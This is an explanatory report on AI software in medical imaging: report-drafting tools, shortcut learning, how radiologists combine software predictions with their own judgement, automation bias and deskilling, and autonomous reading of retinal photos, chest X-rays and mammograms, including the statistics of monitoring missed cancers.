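Several companies want software to write the whole report for a radiologist to correct, and the FDA has given two such products Breakthrough Device Designation. One is First Read, which drafts report text for chest X-rays and is made by Aidoc, whose software runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The other is made by Harrison.ai, which announced its designation in late November 2026. Harrison.ai's product uses earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history as well as the new scan, so it covers more of what a report must include than a tool that looks for a single finding.

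The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review. It does not permit the company to sell the product or mean that the FDA has found it safe or effective. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the drafting software is investigational and that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. Harrison.ai has received clearance for two of its four Breakthrough devices.

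For comparison, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that DeepHealth's chest X-ray software has FDA clearance, but only to help radiologists detect and locate abnormalities. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

Most performance figures for drafting come from the companies. Harrison.ai reports that radiologists in a pilot finished reports 49% faster with a draft. It also reports that, on average across 14 urgent or important findings, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

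The company's *Domain beats generalist where it counts* also cites an outside test, in which radiologists from Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged reports by four systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports by an earlier Harrison.ai model and 16% to 57% of those by the other systems. Even at the highest rate, about one report in four was unacceptable, and a radiologist can't tell which ones without looking at the images.

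CT is harder. *RadMatch* (2026) scores a draft report by matching each of its findings with those in a radiologist's report, which separates missed findings from unsupported ones. The CT models it tested scored below a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. That template misses every abnormality but includes no unsupported ones, so the models' unsupported findings presumably lowered their scores more than their correct findings raised them.

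### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A classifier can learn any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to disease. If most of the sick patients in a collection had their X-rays taken on one machine, the classifier can score well by recognising the machine. Engineers call this shortcut learning. The usual test on scans held back from training does not catch it, because those scans come from the same hospitals and contain the same clue.

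John Zech and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *PLOS Medicine* in 2018 with software that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana, where knowing the hospital didn't help.

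Today's models also use shortcuts, as *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports. A model that takes both text and pictures can sometimes get the answer from the question, for example because doctors tend to ask about the conditions they suspect. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the model can read an X-ray.

Even a model that has learned the right features can do worse on scans that differ from its training data. ProAI's AUC was 0.93 across its pooled outside tests but 0.83 on one public collection of scans. In the two London breast screening services, Google's software kept its AUC but flagged far too many women until researchers reset the threshold. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on newer models still comes from public benchmarks,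 past cases and controlled settings.

The liver study shows that the repair can introduce new errors. Yamagishi and colleagues took the classifier they had trained on RADAR's internal numbers and applied it, unchanged, to 82 scans from a second hospital. It labelled none of the 47 cancers as harmless, but it labelled 14 of the 35 haemangiomas as cancer. Its overall accuracy was 65.9%. They then adjusted its outputs using some of the new hospital's cases. Accuracy rose to 76.8%, but the classifier now labelled six cancers as haemangiomas. Its AUC for telling cancer from haemangioma was 0.96 both before and after the adjustment.

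The adjustment had shifted the balance between missed cancers and false alarms without improving the model's ability to tell the lesions apart. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement, even though more cancers were missed. A classifier built on Merlin's features did worse. At the second hospital it labelled 34 of the 35 haemangiomas as cancer and was right in 32.9% of cases, less than the 42.7% it would have scored by labelling every scan a haemangioma.

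RADAR's own scores held up better at outside hospitals, with an average AUC only about 0.02 lower than in internal testing. So a large and varied training set seems to help. But an average over dozens of conditions can hide a large drop in one of them, and AUC doesn't measure whether the thresholds still suit the new hospital.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. In *Science Advances* in 2025, Yang and colleagues tested vision-language models for chest X-rays on five collections from around the world. The models missed disease more often than board-certified radiologists did in disadvantaged groups such as women and Black patients, and even more often in Black women. If a program finds 92% of cancers in nine-tenths of patients and 72% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 90%. A hospital that sees ten cancers a year in the smaller group could not spot the problem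 from its own records, because one missed case would change the group's measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

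## Whether a radiologist using the software does better than either alone

Hospitals usually guard against the software's mistakes by keeping a radiologist in charge of the result. This works only if the radiologist accepts the software's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. A radiologist who does this badly may do no better than without the software, and worse than the software alone. Researchers have tested this on chest X-rays, CT scans for lung clots and mammograms, and the results vary widely.

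### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 past Stanford patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with software predictions, the X-ray with the patient's history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

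The software was CheXpert, a classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each finding from the image alone. No routine test can confirm most findings on a chest X-ray, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists for their own probabilities and counted a finding as present if their average was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the five specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

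CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Most radiologists would have come closer to the standard, set by five specialists, by copying its answers. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved towards them, reducing the gap between their assessments and the software's by about 18%, but on average they became no more accurate and took 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. The specialists had seen the history too, so part of this gain may come from having the same information as them.

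The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions improved radiologists' performance when CheXpert gave a finding a low probability, and worsened it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. More evidence should not, on average, make someone who weighs it correctly do worse, so the researchers looked for mistakes in how the radiologists weighed it.

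### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

The correct method starts with the radiologist's own odds that the finding is present and multiplies them by a factor for the software's prediction. The factor is how much more often the software gives that prediction to patients who have the finding than to patients who don't. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for mistakes by adding two weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(software's factor) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

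Radiologists who weighed the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the software's evidence and their own. Agarwal and colleagues estimated these weights at 0.26 for the software's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own, so the radiologists relied far too little on the software's evidence relative to their own. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

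The radiologists also used the wrong factor. Because they and the software were looking at the same X-ray, a prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen, and the correct factor counts only the new information in the prediction. In the model that fitted the data best, radiologists treated the prediction as a wholly independent opinion.

Suppose one patient in ten has a certain finding, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The software puts it at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. That score triples the odds for an average patient, but it is low for an X-ray that worries a radiologist this much. If, among such X-rays, the software gives this score twice as often when the finding is absent as when it is present, the radiologist should halve the odds to 1 to 2, which lowers the estimate to 33%.

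| What the radiologist does with the prediction | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% |
| Weighs it correctly | 33% |
| Uses the correct factor but gives it too little weight | 46% |
| Treats it as independent and gives it full weight | 75% |
| Treats it as independent and gives it too little weight | 57% |

A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the prediction too little weight still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, and so gains something from the software. One who also treats the prediction as independent of their own reading raises the estimate in cases where it should fall, and in those cases would do better to ignore the software. In the experiment, when CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, whereas weighing it correctly would have lowered them.

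Distrust of the software doesn't seem to be the main cause. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of its predictions beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated, from the software's prediction, whether each X-ray should be judged by the software alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried a range of costs for a missed finding.

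Radiologists using the software rarely did better than both radiologists alone and the software alone. When the software predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, the prediction helped radiologists, but the software alone did better still and took none of their time. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the prediction.

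This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the software's output with their own judgment. Someone who combined the two correctly would reach an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the software alone, and pairing the radiologist with the software would be the best choice for many more cases. Better training might achieve some of this improvement, but the experiment did not test it.

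The calculation also treats one finding at a time. Software may predict with near certainty that a patient has no cloudy areas in the lungs but give an uncertain prediction about the heart, and a radiologist who opens the X-ray to check the heart will see the lungs as well. The saving would be much smaller than calculated unless the software could give a confident prediction for every finding on the image. Radiologists who know they receive only the doubtful cases may also read them differently, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave to later work.

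### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the software, so it would help to know in advance which ones. Yu, Moehring and colleagues looked for predictors among 140 of them, across 15 findings (*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 2024). Without the software, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With it, some radiologists' errors fell by up to 1.4 points and others' rose by up to 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who would improve.

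Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the software either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on the same patients, weak readers seemed to gain a lot, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate patients for the two measurements. Using the same patients can make the gain look larger because someone who has bad luck with one set of X-rays looks weak and will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without software.

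Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and found that average accuracy across the 15 findings rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists did gain more in this analysis, once Martin allowed for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. That makes sense, because people who know when they are likely to be wrong know when to take advice. But both effects are small, and neither is significant in the subset of 140 radiologists.

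The software's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' figure, seeing it cut the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, seeing it raised their error by 16.8 points. Such large mistakes were very rare, with only 371 readings affected, but they are the ones a radiologist in charge is supposed to catch.

### Lung clots in ordinary practice

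In an experiment, no patient's treatment depends on the radiologist's answer, and radiologists have little time to get used to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, instead studied ordinary practice at eight sites of an American hospital system. They examined 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs), taken before and after the sites adopted detection software between 2019 and 2022. When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

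When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. When it flagged one, they agreed 84% of the time. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Fear of liability for overruling a flag may also have played a part. The study had no independent verdict on each scan, so it could not separate these explanations.

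Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, and the spread was still wide five years after the software arrived. Part of this spread is probably chance, because the software flagged only about one scan in nine and the least busy quarter of radiologists read a median of seven scans each. A radiologist who saw two flags and rejected one would count as rejecting half. Even so, a patient's diagnosis may depend partly on how much the radiologist on duty trusts the software.

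Follow-up scans give weak evidence about whether the radiologist or the software was right. Among patients scanned again within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the software's flag, the radiologist and the software agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. But few patients had a second scan, their doctors had a reason to order it, and clots can form or dissolve within a month.

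The software made no obvious difference to patients. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the software was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, and death rates were roughly unchanged. Its alerts also came too late to speed up urgent cases, since the typical radiologist had already opened the scan 99.7% of the time. There could still have been modest benefits or harms, because the patients and the radiologists changed over the same years.

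### Following wrong suggestions

Automation bias is easiest to measure by deliberately giving radiologists wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

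| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used no real software, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But the experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. Readers might check a product that is wrong once in a hundred cases even less carefully, because they would have fewer chances to become suspicious of it.

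*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested how the software's false alarms affect people reading brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries, with and without the software's marks. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 either way. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern matches the mammography experiment, in which experience also protected readers, though less completely.

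Automation bias is compatible with the finding that radiologists give software too little weight, because a reader can underweight predictions on average and still follow the wrong ones, as Yu and colleagues found for large errors. The form of the advice may also matter. Radiologists in Dratsch's study could accept a suggested category, while those in Agarwal's had to combine the software's probability with their own.

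### Losing the skill

Radiologists who rely on software may also become worse at reading scans without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. These doctors are not radiologists, but the software they use does a similar job to computer-aided detection in mammography.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Romańczyk attributed the drop partly to overreliance on the software, Rogelberg (2025)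 reported in *Fortune*.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against blaming the software alone. Workload is another possible cause, since the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, and busier doctors may miss more.

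The researchers also found a larger drop in centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good few months will tend to fall back afterwards.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

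| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients. Any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would not help a hospital much, because it would normally keep the software and need its doctors' unaided skill only when the system failed or made a mistake.

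The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without software did not decline. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The evidence so far justifies monitoring doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that software worsens it.

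### Trainees who never acquire it

The risk may be greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software but showed no clear gain once they stopped using it. Their detection rate was then 4.4 percentage points higher than at the start, but the increase almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

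Even these doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so it provides little evidence about someone who trains with software from the first day. Radiology trainees learn largely by writing first drafts of reports that a senior radiologist then corrects. If software writes the draft, the trainee no longer has to decide what the image shows before seeing an answer.

In both experiments with wrong suggestions, the most experienced readers were misled least, and they probably learned to read images largely without such software. If years of unaided reading protected them, radiologists who train with software may be less able to catch its errors, even after a long career. But there may be other reasons, such as greater confidence or less enthusiasm for new technology, and we can't tell from these studies which explanation is right.

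Hospitals could have trainees read every scan before seeing the software's result, or set aside some scans for reading without it. Either would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

### Does the software make reading faster?

Software that saved time without changing accuracy might still be worth having. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), 111 radiologists took 3,279 seconds to read 50 chest X-rays without software and 1,926 seconds, or 41% less time, to read another 50 with it. But they always read the set with software second, when they had already practised the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists sped up by getting used to the experiment's screens, and that the software slowed reading slightly.

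*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) is the largest study of everyday work, covering 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals. It measured how long junior radiologists took to draft reports before and after their hospitals introduced software that finds lung nodules. It compared chest scans with scans of other parts of the body, which the software did not read, to allow for other changes in the department. The same 74 radiologists reported both kinds of scan throughout.

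| Minutes to draft a report | Before | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | No data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | No data |

By the second year, Anzhen's radiologists were drafting chest reports 28% faster, while other reports took as long as before. At Changgung, chest reports took about 0.9 minutes longer relative to other scans, though this could be due to chance. Changgung adopted the software later and had no second-year data, so it might have caught up with more time. It also had less to gain, since its radiologists drafted chest reports faster before they had the software than Anzhen's did after two years with it.

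Anzhen's second year came after the start of the Covid pandemic, which may have changed which patients had chest scans, and so how long the reports took. The researchers also timed only the first draft, which a senior radiologist then reviews, so the 28% saving would be a smaller percentage of the time spent on the whole report.

### Why the screening trials look better

In the breast screening studies MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists using software found more cancers, with no clear rise in recalls. These studies differed from the chest X-ray experiment in several ways that could explain the different results.

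Screening software does a narrower task than CheXpert and is probably more accurate. CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, while Google's mammography software reached 0.98 in London. More than 99% of screened women don't have cancer, so good software can make confident negative predictions for most mammograms, and those were the predictions that helped in the chest experiment.

In MASAI, the software gave advice and also determined how many people read each mammogram, which directed more of their attention to the risky ones. This resembles the sorting that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, except that at least one person still read every image.

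The timing and form of the advice differed too. MASAI's radiologists were supposed to read the image before turning on the software's marks, and PRAIM's software gave a warning only after a radiologist had cleared a case it rated suspicious. In both studies the software pointed to a particular spot, which a radiologist can check, whereas CheXpert gave only a probability. An unaided first reading can't be the whole explanation, though, because one version of the chest experiment included it and there was still no average gain.

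The chest experiment may also underrate the software, because the standard was the opinion of five specialists. If the software correctly detected something they had overlooked, the finding would have counted as a mistake. A biopsy, by contrast, can show that a cancer found with the help of software is real.

The British arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study had good software that marked the right spot, but they dismissed so many correct flags that sensitivity rose by only about one percentage point. This makes it more likely that MASAI's gain came partly from how the software directed radiologists' attention, although no trial has separated that effect from the effect of accurate marking.

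ScreenTrustCAD is the clearest case here of a radiologist and the software together beating either one alone. One radiologist with the software found more cancers than either two radiologists or the software alone, and the gain came from having the radiologist and the software judge each mammogram independently. MASAI and PRAIM did not test the software alone, so they do not show that radiologists with software beat the software itself.

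## Which scans software can report with no radiologist

Radiologists who check the software's answers do not always improve them, so it may make sense to let software report some scans by itself. Regulators already allow this for retinal photographs of people with diabetes, chest X-rays that show nothing wrong and, since September 2026, clearly normal screening mammograms.

### Marking, grading and issuing a result

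Software that marks a finding circles a spot on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to judge it. Software that grades a finding also rates how suspicious the spot is or says what type it is, such as a mass or a calcium deposit. In both cases, the radiologist decides what the report says. Software that issues the result decides that the mammogram is normal, and the woman gets that result without a doctor looking at the images.

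The same classifier could do all three jobs. PRAIM tested software from the German company Vara. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes that almost all modern breast software, including Vara's, has until now worked by grading. According to DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables*, legal and ethical reasons and patient preference mean that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation of a mammogram, even where software has replaced the second reader.

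### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first software in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the image. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph patients' eyes, and the software identifies which patients need to see an eye specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the software does not make the final diagnosis.

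*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. It compared the software's answers with those of a specialist centre that had more detailed images. The software's sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The uncertainty range for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, extends below the target. The software could not judge the photographs of about 4% of patients.

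Almost a quarter of the participants had more than mild disease. In a similar population, about 420 of every 10,000 people whom the software cleared would have more than mild disease. That rate would be unacceptable in a cancer test, but it is tolerable here because the disease usually worsens slowly, patients should have another test within a year, and many would otherwise not be tested. According to figures cited in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024), only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes have the recommended yearly examination, and only 30–40% do in smaller health systems and among poorer patients in cities.

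If 1,000 people have the disease and 55% of them see an eye doctor who never misses it, the doctor finds 550 cases. If all 1,000 instead had the software test at their usual clinic, it would find about 840, after allowing for unusable photographs. The software finds more disease despite being less accurate, as long as people take the test and see the specialist afterwards. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes that supports the assumption that people will take the test. Everyone offered the software completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those whom the clinic referred to an eye specialist in the usual way.

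American clinics have nevertheless used such software very little. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports on the records of almost five million Americans with diabetes. Only 3,440 of them, fewer than one in 1,000, had an eye test billed as autonomous AI between 2021 and 2023, and the yearly rate barely changed. The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. Most of those clinics may use it rarely, but many may also be outside the 62 organisations in the study.

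Products for this task also differ greatly. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight CE-marked (European-certified) systems on about 200,000 routine English screening visits. Depending on the system, the software detected 83.7% to 98.7% of disease that needed referral and wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of healthy people. A hospital therefore needs evidence on the specific product it plans to buy.

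### Normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Its task is much broader than that of IDx-DR, because it has to rule out pneumonia, tumours, collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts, broken ribs and many other abnormalities before it can report an X-ray as normal.

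In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues tested the software on X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, most of them abnormal. It flagged 99% of the abnormal X-rays, a much higher share than the hospitals' own radiologists had reported. Catching that many meant clearing only 28% of the normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays. Of the roughly 130 X-rays it cleared, ten were abnormal, one of them critically.

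Clearing one X-ray in twelve saves a hospital little time, especially since normal X-rays are quick to read. It would save more time among healthy people having routine check-ups. A CE mark allows hospitals to buy the product but does not show how many use it without a radiologist.

### Clearly normal mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it may report it as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women who come to a clinic with a lump or other symptoms.

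Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* (2022) describes Vara's study of nearly 1.2 million stored German mammograms, in which the software decided the cases it was confident about and passed the others to radiologists. This combination did better than either the software or the radiologists alone. In 2025 Vara obtained a certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*.

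Vara credits the new certificate to its monitoring system, ATMON, more than to the classifier. By the company's account, ATMON works as follows:

1. It sets the operating point separately for each screening site.
2. It checks daily performance signals and whether the software is running properly, and looks for changes in the X-ray machines.
3. It also follows the site's recall rate and the number of cancers its radiologists find.
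4. If any of these measures moves outside fixed limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram.

Neither the press release nor Muff's longer post gives the limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software, and gave two different figures on the same day for its share of the German screening programme. It also notes that PRAIM, the main study behind the certificate, did not test the software working alone, since two radiologists still read every mammogram. Vara paid for that study, according to MedTech Dive.

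Screening programmes have not yet adopted autonomous triage. Muff did not expect them to do so immediately, and any rollout depends on national guidelines. Independent specialists are cautious. Amy Patel, who directs a breast centre in Missouri, said in *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026) that autonomous reading was not inherently a bad idea, but she asked whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to remove the human reader. Despite the monitoring, she worried that an algorithm might develop in unintended ways. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, sees AI as a way to increase what radiologists can do without replacing them. Software that works as the second reader beside a radiologist is closer to routine use. Another company, Lunit, announced in September that its product would do this in Stockholm.

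### How many cancers the software would miss

In PRAIM, the software labelled 57% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. Eisemann and colleagues report how many cancers the radiologists found in those mammograms.

| Mammograms labelled normal | Read with Vara's viewer | Read without it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 | 262,055 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 | 3,067 |
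| Cancers found | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

If nobody had read these mammograms, at least 45 women would have left screening with a cancer that a radiologist would have found. The true number is probably higher. Radiologists using the viewer could see the "normal" label and typically spent 16 seconds on such a mammogram, compared with 30 seconds on one with no label. They may therefore have overlooked some cancers, which would explain why they found fewer than radiologists working without the viewer. The difference could also be due to chance, but 2.3 per 10,000 is the safer estimate, and at that rate the software would have missed about 60 cancers.

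Human readers miss many more cancers than that. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, double reading in Germany detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If the rate was the same in PRAIM, where radiologists found 2,881 cancers, they missed about 1,200, or 27 for every 10,000 women screened. Many of those were probably invisible on the mammogram. Leaving the "normal" mammograms unread would have added about one more missed cancer per 10,000.

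Automation would also spare some healthy women a recall. Radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and 3,022 of them did not have cancer. That is 67 healthy women recalled for each cancer found, compared with about six among all women recalled in the study.

Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the software had reported these mammograms without a radiologist. The software group would have had 15% fewer recalls than the control group and 16.7% more cancers detected, compared with 17.6% more in the real study. The extra cancers came largely from the system's warnings to radiologists about suspicious cases, so a programme that adopted only the automatic clearing would not find most of them. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer mammograms but saved only about 43% of their reading time, because they spent an average of 39 seconds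 on mammograms labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

The share of cancers missed depends on where developers set the threshold and on how good the software is:

| Study | Human reading removed | Share of radiologists' cancer finds that software would clear |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, strict threshold | 17% | 1% |
| 2019, looser threshold | 47% | 7% |
| PRAIM | 57% | 1.6% |
| Norway, 2026 | 70% | 2.7% |

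The 2019 figures come from *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which used 2,652 mammograms with a far higher share of cancers than a clinic sees. The Norwegian figures come from 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026). The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer software seems to clear more mammograms while missing the same share of cancers.

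None of these figures supports Mitchell Katz's proposal that radiologists look only at what software flags as abnormal, if "flags" has its usual meaning. Vara's software left 43% of mammograms to radiologists, whereas a program that flags 2% of women would leave the other 98% with no radiologist reading their mammograms. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD is better evidence for Katz's proposal, because software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a range of uncertainty for that comparison from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more.

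### Why proof needs large numbers

A programme that checks about 30,000 mammograms cleared by the software and finds no cancer can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than one cancer in every 10,000 mammograms it clears. If the true rate were one in 10,000 or higher, the chance of finding no cancer in 30,000 cleared mammograms would be at most 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases checked. After 300 cleared scans with no misses, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Any miss increases the number needed:

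| Missed cancers found | Cleared mammograms needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

If software clears 57% of mammograms, a study would need to screen about 53,000 women to get 30,000 cleared mammograms, then follow the women for two or three years to find missed cancers. PRAIM was large enough for this test, and its result rules out a rate below one in 10,000, because 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms implies a rate of at least 1.2 per 10,000 even before counting interval cancers. A programme would have to accept a higher rate or use a stricter threshold that clears fewer women.

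Software also changes faster than researchers can follow patients. Vara updated its product ten times during the 20 months of PRAIM and replaced the underlying AI models three times. Developers can test each new model on stored mammograms, but those images come from older machines.

### What monitoring can catch

The same arithmetic limits what a system like ATMON can detect. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women over the study, or 24,000 a year. Each year the software would clear about 13,600 women and miss about three cancers. If its miss rate doubled, it would miss about six, but a site whose software hadn't changed would also miss six or more about one year in ten. One site's count of missed cancers therefore can't show that the miss rate has doubled, and the programme would learn of most missed cancers only when women developed symptoms or came back for the next round.

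A change in the share of mammograms the software clears shows up much sooner. If a new X-ray machine raised that share from 57% to 65%, the site would probably notice within about a week. Kelly and colleagues caught the threshold problem in London this way. A fault that left the share unchanged, such as a new weakness with one type of tumour, would be much harder to spot.

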